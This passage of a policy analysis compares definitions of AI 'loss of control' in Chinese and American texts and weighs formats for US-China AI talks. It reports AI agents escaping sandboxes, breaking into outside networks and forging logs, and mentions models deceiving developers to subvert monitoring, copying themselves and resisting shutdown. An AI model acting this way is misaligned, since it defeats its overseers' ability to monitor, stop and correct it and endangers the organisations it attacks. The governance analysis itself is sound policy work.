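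Chinese models can cause similar problems. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Hugging Face had used another Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, to analyse the July break-in because the more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

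### How researchers define it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems are no longer under "anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It found that current systems show early signs of the necessary abilities, but not at levels that would make such a scenario possible.

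The 2025 edition had required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses that wording. The difference would affect how quickly officials could classify an event as loss of control. If nobody knows how to stop a system, the event meets the older definition on the first day. Under the newer one, someone has to estimate the cost of stopping the system or show that stopping it is impossible, which could take months.

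*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) prefers the newer wording because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. But the definition doesn't mention catastrophe, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that cases in which people can never regain control would vary in severity.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, defines loss of control as a system going so far beyond its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to a safe state. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes this definition, to which the institute adds warning levels from 0 to 5. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the paper described loss of control as "poorly defined to date", and *Signals in the Noise* notes that even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails has technically escaped control.

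*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much wider definition, under which developers have lost control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The paper also separates active loss of control, in which a system gets round human oversight or opposes it, from passive loss, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or fear falling behind. For example, a ministry could lose control passively by gradually letting software decide whom to investigate, even if there were no incident to report.

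These definitions mostly describe the loss and take the meaning of "control" for granted, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. The paper also argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. A swarm of agents that brought down a country's payment system would be an example, even if the agents did nothing with the power this gave them.

### What shikong covers

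The Chinese word for loss of control, shikong (失控), combines the characters for "lose" and "control". People use it for a skidding car, an unruly crowd or someone's temper. It can describe a car without mentioning a driver, so it doesn't specify who has lost control.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document without the force of law, first described a loss-of-control scenario in September 2024. Version 2.0 appeared a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interpreted version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The Chinese text of version 2.0 says that AI might one day make a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence, obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and risk competing with humans for control.

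That passage's heading uses the phrase tuoli renlei kongzhi (脱离人类控制), "breaking away from human control", and the passage doesn't use the word shikong. The same framework uses shikong in a new principle about preventing risks that threaten humanity's survival and development. It also uses the word for loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which terrorists might obtain through AI, even if the AI does exactly what its user asks. A translator who writes "loss of control" each time will conflate AI that escapes human control with AI that obeys malicious users.

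Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) includes a bilingual entry by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. Li found no established Chinese definition of shikong (loss of control) for AI and proposed one. In his English version, loss of control occurs if an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or if people can't effectively oversee it and intervene. The Chinese version uses "cannot operate" instead of "fails to operate", so a single mistake might count as loss of control in English but not in Chinese. The English passage on weapons knowledge also contains an error, "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese. Negotiators would need to check both versions because of these differences.

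Li also quotes a Chinese white paper on AI agents that defines "behavioural" loss of control more narrowly. The agent must leave its predefined course because of mismatched goals, failed resource management or drift as it evolves, and this must have unpredictable physical consequences. Under this definition, an attack that damaged only data wouldn't count.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity standards, prepared it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee raises a different worry in the preface. It writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development through models that improve themselves, and it wants people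 to watch whether the pace and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Control here means control over the development of AI as a whole, which could be lost without any single system escaping.

The rules for agents are more practical. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that a policy issued in May by the internet regulator and two other government bodies lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. That standard would bind companies once in force, so its wording could matter more in practice than the framework's.

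### What American law offers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lists loss of control of a frontier model among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The act doesn't define loss of control.

Another item covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts even if it has not yet caused harm, provided it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

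The federal government appears not to have published its own definition of loss of control. Trump signed an order in June on voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, but Chen reported in September that the administration had not released the criteria. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that behaving contrary to human instructions would qualify. The bill is not binding and does not represent the administration's view.

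### Where the definitions differ

| Text | What has gone wrong | Must control be hard to regain? | Must harm have occurred? | Does a human order exclude the case? | Risk or event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes | No | Only if someone still controls the system | A future event, discussed as a risk |
| Institute for Security and Technology | A system exceeds its limits and its operator can't contain it | Yes, for the operator | Not necessarily | Yes, if the order intended the outcome | An event, with warning levels |
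| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* | Developers can't reliably predict or steer the system | No | No | The paper studies only cases that people didn't intend | An event |
| Framework 2.0, on breaking away from human control | AI gains resources and competes with people for control | Not stated | No | Not stated | A risk |
| Li's proposal | AI misses human goals, or people can't oversee it | No | No | Not stated | An event |
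| SB 53, on loss of control | Not defined | No | Yes, death or injury | Not stated | An event |

For the talks, the most important difference between definitions of loss of control is probably whether they require that control can't be regained. If the governments include that requirement, they will have nothing to discuss until it is too late to do much. If they leave it out, they will have to deal with every misbehaving agent, even one that an engineer quickly switches off.

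A definition that requires harm makes cases easier to verify, since an injury leaves evidence. But it also excludes near misses, such as an agent entering a hospital's network and leaving without changing anything. The two sides could learn from these cases without anyone being hurt.

Loss of control is harder to define when a person gave the order. A person may ask an AI system for something legitimate and the system may commit a crime in response, as happened when OpenAI asked for hacking inside a test. A person may also release a dangerous system on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that loss of control can be accidental or intentional, and mentions deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems. A definition that excluded every case with a human order would let a government avoid questions by saying that someone had authorised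 the system's launch.

### Three cases

On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The software wasn't AI, so none of the definitions strictly covers the incident. But suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model made the same mistake today.

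In the third case, a commander sends a military drone to destroy an armoured vehicle. The drone's recognition software misidentifies a bus as the target, and the drone attacks it. The operator could have called the drone back at any moment but saw no reason to.

| Definition | Hugging Face | AI trading agent | Military drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No: OpenAI regained control | No: staff can switch it off | No: the operator still had control |
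| Institute for Security and Technology | Arguable for the days before OpenAI found out | Arguable until staff find the fault | No, unless the operator can't call it back |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* | Yes | Yes | Probably not: developers expect some recognition errors |
| Framework 2.0, on breaking away from human control | No: no sign that the agents sought power over people | No | No |
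| Li's proposal | Yes, for both of his reasons | Yes | Yes in English, doubtful in Chinese |
| SB 53, on loss of control | No: no injury | No: no injury | Unclear, and only if a frontier model ran the drone |

Lawyers could reasonably dispute several of these answers. The disagreement over Hugging Face is striking because it is the case that alarmed both governments, yet neither the leading scientific definition nor the framework's best-known passage covers it.

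SB 53 might still cover the incident under its item on deception, because the agents forged logs. OpenAI could reply that the agents did so during a test. A prosecutor would answer that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The two sides would then have to argue about whether the forgery showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The definition in the white paper on agents gives almost the opposite result. It would exclude the Hugging Face incident, because the damage was to computer systems, and might include the drone incident, because the mistake had physical consequences. But the drone's mistake was a simple recognition error, which doesn't clearly fit any of the three causes the white paper lists.

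If an enemy had jammed the operator's radio link, nobody could have called the drone back, and the operator would have lost control under the institute's definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would probably still exclude this case, because the drone runs specialised software and would soon run out of fuel. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen concerns whether people take part in decisions, and a commander approved this attack. A rule about human involvement and a definition of loss of control can therefore classify the same attack differently.

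### Whose control

The texts also differ on who is supposed to have control. It can be anyone in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it is the operator in the institute's definition and the developer in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence*. Chinese texts usually refer to humans or humanity.

If a criminal steals a frontier model and uses it to rob banks, its developer can no longer steer it, but the criminal can, so the model is not outside "anyone's control". The difference between the developer's control and anyone's control matters even more for open-weight models, because their developers can't direct or withdraw every copy. If negotiators made the developer's control the test, an American official could argue that every open-weight release is a loss of control, and most leading Chinese companies release their models that way. Beijing would see this as bringing the technology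 dispute back into the talks. Negotiators could avoid singling out Chinese companies by testing whether any responsible person can still stop the particular copy causing trouble.

Li suggests using two tests from international law that courts have applied to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it finances, trains or equips the group and also helps plan or coordinate its operations. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the particular acts. Li would put an AI system in the group's place. Since OpenAI had trained and equipped the agents and organised the test, it would have had overall control, but not effective control of an attack it never ordered. A company could then be responsible for agents it had no practical way to stop at the time. Officials would do well to use separate terms for responsibility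 and the ability to intervene.

### What Chinese and American leaders mean

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July, in which he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, chose the quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. Beijing had already raised the idea in 2023, when China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared uncontrolled AI to a runaway wild horse and said people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

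Xi's phrase states a goal, but it doesn't help an official decide whether an agent that was loose for a week had been under human control. The internet regulator has been more specific. Chen reported that it had warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks" shortly before the September talks. Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, may have been giving the same warning on 1 September when, according to Outlook India, she called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get round safety limits and attack real systems outside. Her description matches what happened at Hugging Face almost exactly, so it is a better starting point for the talks than the framework's self-aware machine.

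Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is instead concerned mainly with political security, according to Mint. Mint reports that his September article in the state-run magazine *China Cyberspace* warned of fake videos and recordings of senior officials, which foreign actors could use to destabilise Chinese society, and of foreign intelligence agencies using AI for "large-scale espionage". An AI system could do all this while obeying its user perfectly. The control at risk is then the Party's control over information and society, which American negotiators will not want to protect. Chen's concern does overlap with an American engineer's in the case of a runaway system that disrupted the whole country, since that could also weaken the Party's rule.

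Chinese statements also use "loss of control" to make political arguments. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a Global Times editorial of 13 September, which said that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". A day later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised fearmongering about AI. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that on 15 September he responded to warnings from the American AI industry by calling for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control". The Chinese government can consistently believe that the danger is real and suspect that American companies use it to preserve their lead.

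American statements vary as much. Bessent spoke of runaway AI, but on 8 September he also said the United States couldn't pause development "because the Chinese won't pause". That summer, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The preface to Framework 3.0 expresses nearly the same concern. The two are probably the closest match between published Chinese and American texts on the subject, though the American one comes from employees and companies rather than the US government.

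Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing- and Singapore-based research group Concordia AI, thinks experts in the two countries "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. The evidence supports his claim about experts. The evidence that the two countries' security establishments agree is weaker, because Chen Yixin's examples mostly concern what foreign governments do with AI.

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told the American broadcaster NBC in an interview that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence (SI), that both had a strong interest in it, and that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails".

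It isn't clear which definition he meant. The summary at the top of the article says the leaders didn't define superintelligence, but the body applies the remark to the word "minimum". BigGo, a news aggregator, converts sums of money into yen, so the quotation may have been translated into Japanese and back. The remark is fair evidence that the presidents left important terms undefined. It doesn't establish that they discussed a definition of superintelligence and failed to agree on one, and it doesn't mention loss of control.

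### The Center for American Progress proposal

Shortly before the September talks, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, published the most detailed American plan for putting loss of control on the agenda. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the American side open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and take questions from the Chinese side. The Americans would then ask whether China was open to "pacing the frontier", meaning ways to moderate the speed of AI development.

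The paper lists five results to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both sides to slow down
- a working group with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries will publish their research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which called for distinguishing such threats from mere technological competition. Many observers read the post as setting out Beijing's conditions. Conner and his colleagues would accept this distinction as the starting point, begin with a narrow definition and widen it later. Citing Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, they acknowledge that China has many definitions of loss of control.

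They expect Beijing to be interested because it probably fears an American laboratory rushing out a dangerous model more than it fears its own companies. This is their inference, but it fits Chen Yixin's choice of American models as examples. They also argue that neither side has to trust the other, as long as both understand the danger.

By the end of September, the governments had announced a communication channel and another exchange, which roughly match two of the five proposals. They had not published a definition, a promise to share research or a joint statement on loss of control.

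The briefing is the best part of the plan. It would begin with known facts, and the Chinese side couldn't easily treat it as an accusation because the embarrassment was American. The paper quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who considers the attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like. The Americans could keep to the published reports and leave out how the agents got past the safeguards. Afterwards they could reasonably ask for a similar account of the next Chinese incident.

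Tying the definition to a slowdown is more doubtful. If calling an event a "genuine security threat" obliges a country to slow its laboratories, each government will prefer a definition that never applies to its own. According to CNA, China Daily had already called American executives' appeals for slower development a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The governments are more likely to describe an incident honestly if they treat how to respond to it as a separate decision.

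The phrase "genuine security threat" is also much wider than loss of control. It could cover a stolen model or a deepfake of a minister, and Chen Yixin would probably include both. The word "genuine" doesn't settle what counts, because the two sides would still have to agree on which threats are genuine.

### A definition or a list of events

The governments could instead agree on a list of events that both consider serious. Texts from both countries already describe candidates. Wang's warning describes an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks outside systems, and SB 53 describes a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. Framework 2.0 mentions AI that copies itself, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both copying and resistance to shutdown as abilities that researchers can track. The governments would have to decide separately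 how serious an event must be before one notifies the other.

Engineers can usually establish whether an event on such a list took place. For example, they can check the records to see whether an agent entered another company's network, without deciding what it was trying to achieve or whether humanity had lost control of it. The Hugging Face incident would qualify, the trading agent would qualify only if it had resisted its operators, and the drone would not qualify.

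Countries have dealt with a disputed term this way before. UN members have never agreed on a comprehensive definition of terrorism, partly because they disagree about whether it should cover armed resistance and violence by states. But they have concluded treaties against particular acts, including aircraft hijacking in 1970 and hostage-taking in 1979, which governments can prosecute without deciding whether they count as terrorism. The United States and China have joined both treaties.

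A list of failures will go out of date because it can include only those that people have already seen or imagined. Before 2026, few officials would have thought of a message board run by 1,200 agents. A list also misses passive loss of control, in which people gradually give up decisions without any event that would raise an alarm. The governments could review the list every year and add a general item for any AI system that its operator tried to stop and couldn't. Passive loss of control would need a different discussion about which decisions people should keep.

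Severity needs its own scale. Chinese regulators have some experience with this. China Briefing describes a draft standard that grades how risky AI applications are on five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major". The Institute for Security and Technology has six warning levels for how close a system has come to escaping control. Officials could still write a short common scale for incidents, based on how long the system was out of control and what it damaged.

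Diplomats might object that defining loss of control this precisely is unnecessary or even harmful, because vague wording lets both sides claim agreement and they might reach none without it. Trump and Xi could both endorse "human control" tomorrow, and that public commitment would have some use, since it would give officials permission to meet and each government could quote it when the other behaved badly.

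But the presidents have already given that permission, and the officials now have to decide what to talk about. If Beijing used the incident channel to complain that a satirical video was a loss of control, Washington would stop taking its messages seriously. Beijing would do the same if Washington sent a warning each time a Chinese company published an open-weight model. A vague definition would allow both complaints, and the governments would discover the misunderstanding during an incident, when they had the least time to resolve it.

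They could find out earlier by giving both delegations the same ten closed cases, including Hugging Face and the Kimi K3 test in Britain. Each delegation would independently mark the cases it would want to hear about. The presidents could keep their general phrase in public, while officials worked from the cases both delegations had marked.

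## Choosing the form of the talks and who takes part

Engineers and investigators are the right people to mark up ten closed cases, but few of them can commit their governments to anything. Presidents can make commitments but won't study the cases. The two countries have six main ways of dealing with each other on AI, and each needs different people.

| Form | What it can deliver | Who must attend | How it tends to fail |
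|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | A general principle, and permission for officials to meet | The presidents and their closest aides | Nobody writes down the terms or carries them out |
| Standing official dialogue | An agenda, regular meetings and decisions when agencies disagree | A senior politician with authority over several agencies | One side suspends it to protest about something else |
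| Technical working group | Common terms, comparisons of methods, agreed forms | Government specialists, with company engineers for some cases | The specialists lack permission to say anything useful |
| Police cooperation | Arrests, evidence, frozen accounts | Investigators and prosecutors | One side suspects a political motive behind a request |
| Contact between laboratories | Fast warnings about misuse and runaway agents | Safety and security staff from the companies | Lawyers or governments forbid it, or rivals fear losing an advantage |
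| Unofficial talks | Draft wording and frank explanations | Scholars, former officials and company staff | The participants agree and the governments ignore them |

Leaders can make statements quickly, but their governments can easily fail to follow through. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the Shenzhen meeting contains the understanding on military AI that Bessent described. Agencies therefore have no text to carry out. The two sides did agree in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now communicate more closely to put the presidents' understandings into practice.

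Trade is an example of how long that takes. The presidents agreed on a Board of Trade in May, and officials held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The board's working group on agriculture met in Beijing ten days later to discuss regulation and market access, UDN reported. Getting from a summit to a meeting of specialists took six months, on a subject that the consultant George Chen considers relatively easy. Neither government has announced a working group on AI.

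### Geneva, May 2024

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the disappointing Geneva talks on a mismatch between the delegations. They describe the American side as a team of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. They write that China sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion moved from the risks of AI to politics and trade.

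But according to the Chinese account of the meeting, Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy and national security, and were not engineers. Chhabra's White House office had also worked on the chip controls that the Chinese had come to complain about.

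Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Beijing said it had firmly opposed American restrictions on Chinese AI, and it called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Because these complaints came from the capitals, a Chinese delegation of only engineers would have had to deliver them too, so matching the two delegations' job titles wouldn't have kept the agenda on safety.

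More engineers might still have helped after the delegation leaders had delivered their complaints, when specialists could have worked on one narrow problem. The two sides announced no working group of this kind in Geneva, and they held no second round. The American election that November and the change of government afterward would have made a second round difficult anyway.

### Bessent and He Lifeng

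In 2026 the United States put a cabinet member in charge of its side of the talks, but for months outsiders did not know who his Chinese counterpart would be. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's seven-member top body. They worried that his presence would make the first meeting somewhat political. In early September, Reuters reported in a story carried by The Korea Times that Vice Premier He Lifeng could lead the Chinese side. It named Ding Xuexiang, a Standing Committee member who coordinates technology policy, as an alternative, and said the two governments' senior science officials, Michael Kratsios and Yin Hejun, might attend.

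China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within the economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Chinese text of the announcement, carried by Wallstreetcn, identifies He Lifeng as the lead official for China and Bessent as the lead for the US. The other members of the delegations are still unknown, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the incident channel either.

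The two men are closer in rank than the delegation leaders in Geneva were, but both are economic officials, and AI was only one of the subjects they had to cover. Reuters' sources had expected a meeting only about AI. Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report, reports that the plan was instead for a few hours of talks in New York on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic questions, with working-level talks that might continue until the Monday. Bessent expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models.

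A senior American official told Axios that it made sense for the Treasury to lead because Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, run policy towards China. Axios also described Bessent as trusted by companies and infrastructure operators. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China makes a related point about investment. He thinks the choice of lead agency matters most in borderline cases, and that the Treasury is slower than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of dealing with China. In the AI dialogue, that attitude could make the American side more willing to keep talking during a chip dispute. It could also tempt both leads to trade safety measures for concessions on soybeans or rare earths.

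The Chinese commerce ministry wants follow-up work to stay within the trade consultations. This gives the AI talks a regular venue, which the Geneva talks never had. But the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if the two governments fail to extend it and stop meeting on trade, the AI talks will lose that venue.

### The dispute over purpose

American specialists disagree about what the talks should try to achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to exchange tests, research and safety practices without bargaining. They call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. It means that neither country would adopt a safeguard only because the other had promised to do the same. They don't want the talks to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. They think the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons already worked this way, because the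 governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons for the policy.

This approach most closely matches what the two governments have accepted. The September texts commit them to "exchange views", and Bessent told his New York audience that he expected an exchange of good practice, according to The Straits Times. But the approach relies on each country wanting to be careful anyway. A laboratory that learns of a better test from its foreign rival may still skip the test if the rival is about to release a stronger model.

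Chris McGuire would deal with that problem directly, through safety agreements that MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", together with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Neither government has accepted such an agreement. Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA reported, and China's foreign ministry rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown. Beijing would also notice that McGuire calls only the American constraints modest. His plan might become realistic after a serious accident, but officials who proposed it at a first working meeting would go well beyond their instructions.

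Paul Triolo wants a mechanism for managing crises, with red lines that both sides define. The governments have accepted the mechanism by agreeing to set up an incident channel, but no published text contains a red line. In his contribution to the DigiChina forum, Triolo also asks Washington to consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the same forum that Beijing might be interested because it fears that American companies will build powerful hacking tools, deny Chinese companies access to them, and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics exposed.

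MacCarthy and Schonander's objection to red lines applies only to the next phase, and they would allow urgent contact between scheduled meetings. They therefore disagree with Triolo mostly about timing, while McGuire wants a different kind of talks. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system, a subject between these positions. Each government could explain the duties it imposes on its own companies without asking the other to copy them. If one of them imposed hardly any, the comparison would soon turn into an argument about norms.

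Another reason some Americans support the talks is to learn about AI in China. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that talking gives Washington "visibility" into China's successes and failures with AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that she also asked whether the United States wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress. But Chinese officials can read it too, and if they expect the United States to use the meetings for spying, they will send people who know little or have orders to say little.

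### The proposed AI Risk and Incident Dialogue

The most developed plan for a standing body comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. In the institute's proposal, Godek and Elmgren give an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue four tasks:

- to develop shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- to exchange information routinely on risks, incidents and domestic rules
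- to set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- to consult after an incident and review what happened

A coordinating group would run the talks, under representatives appointed by each government. Subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry would discuss both civilian and military questions. Existing defence channels, such as the telephone link between the two defence ministries, would handle military AI in the physical world. The groups would meet regularly, and the governments would introduce the structure in phases.

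The second task is almost exactly what the governments agreed to in September, and the third builds on the incident channel. The review after an incident would be new, and engineers would learn the most from it. But it would require a government to explain, weeks later, what its own company or agency had done wrong, when it would rather forget the matter.

The coordinating group is partly modeled on the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, in which cabinet members from both countries met every year from 2009 to 2016. Those meetings could settle disputes between agencies, but they grew very large. The last one produced a list of more than 100 outcomes on the strategic side alone, many of them promises to hold further meetings. An AI body with civilian and military subgroups could produce a similarly long list unless someone limited it.

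### The maritime agreement of 1998

Godek and Elmgren take the basic format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' defence ministers signed in Beijing in January 1998. It provides for annual meetings, working groups and special meetings at which officers discuss how to keep their ships and aircraft safe when they come close to each other. The two defence ministries agreed on rules for these encounters separately, in 2014 and 2015, and those rules are not legally binding.

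The agreement's first severe test came in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days. That September, officers from the two sides held a special meeting in Guam under the agreement. The Americans wanted to discuss how to fly safely near each other, while the Chinese wanted the surveillance flights to stop. More than two decades later, American officers still blame the danger of interceptions on how Chinese pilots fly, while Chinese officers blame it on the presence of the American aircraft.

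Beijing has repeatedly interrupted the meetings to protest over other disputes. It froze military contacts after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again in 2010 over US arms sales to Taiwan. In December 2020 the Chinese officers didn't appear at a scheduled video meeting. The US command in the Pacific accused China of failing to honour the agreement, and the Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. Beijing cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024.

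The agreement has outlasted all of these breaks, which supports Godek and Elmgren's view that narrow, regular talks can survive. It is harder to show that the agreement made anyone safer. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft over two years, more than in the previous decade. American commanders reported fewer after Biden and Xi met that November, several months before the maritime meetings restarted. This suggests that an order from the top changed the pilots' behaviour more than the officers' discussions did, although the discussions may have helped keep such orders clear.

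AI officials would face a similar disagreement. American negotiators may want to discuss how a Chinese company could release an open-weight model more safely, while Chinese negotiators may want to know why American laboratories build hacking models at all. The maritime talks also have the advantage that every participant belongs to the armed forces and can give orders to the crews involved. AI talks would lack this advantage because the people who run AI agents mostly work for private companies.

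### Contact between laboratories

One option is for the companies to talk to each other. According to one of Reuters' anonymous sources, Washington floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Neither of the September texts includes this idea.

AI laboratories can see things that governments can't. If Anthropic closes a criminal group's account and the group moves to a Chinese model the next day, a short warning could save the Chinese company weeks. Companies would also benefit from knowing whom to call abroad when they find someone else's AI agent in their networks. There is a small precedent for treating laboratories from both countries alike. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.AI, signed the same voluntary safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

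Competition law is an obstacle, though probably a manageable one. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to break these rules if the sharing was properly designed. Sharing a list of stolen accounts is therefore fairly safe. An agreement between laboratories to delay their next models would be much riskier, because customers could argue that the companies conspired to limit supply. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also covers agreements between competitors, with exemptions for purposes such as technical progress and the public interest.

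Lawyers can write an agreement that avoids problems with competition law more easily than one that avoids problems with the two governments. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An American company therefore has to assume that anything it tells a Chinese laboratory could reach the Ministry of State Security, whatever the engineers there intend. Some exchanges would still be worthwhile, such as the warning about the criminal group, which would do little harm if the ministry saw it.

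The American government also controls what its laboratories may share. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. An engineer who described Mythos's behaviour in detail to a Chinese colleague could face legal trouble. Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

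The companies don't trust each other either. Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable to help build Kimi K3. Anthropic would be reluctant to tell Moonshot how it detects suspicious customers, because the same methods detect copying. The two governments could start with a written list of what laboratories may exchange, limited to closed accounts, the time and type of an attack, and a contact who can be reached at night. They would have to exempt those items from their own export rules, and the list should exclude prices, release dates and the design of models.

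"Police themselves" could also mean that companies rather than governments decide which models are safe, which is a much larger role than sharing warnings. The June order on Fable suggests that even the Trump administration doesn't leave that decision entirely to the companies.

### Unofficial talks and Craig Mundie

Scholars and former officials have kept talking when their governments wouldn't. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue received money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and met in neutral countries. By its ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the participants had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi announced the same principle nine months later. The order of events suggests that the unofficial talks helped, though officials could have reached such a basic principle without them.

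The two teams also compared six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set out what each government's agencies had published and showed where the texts differed, without trying to write a common definition. This method would suit "loss of control" well, because neither delegation would have to give up its wording.

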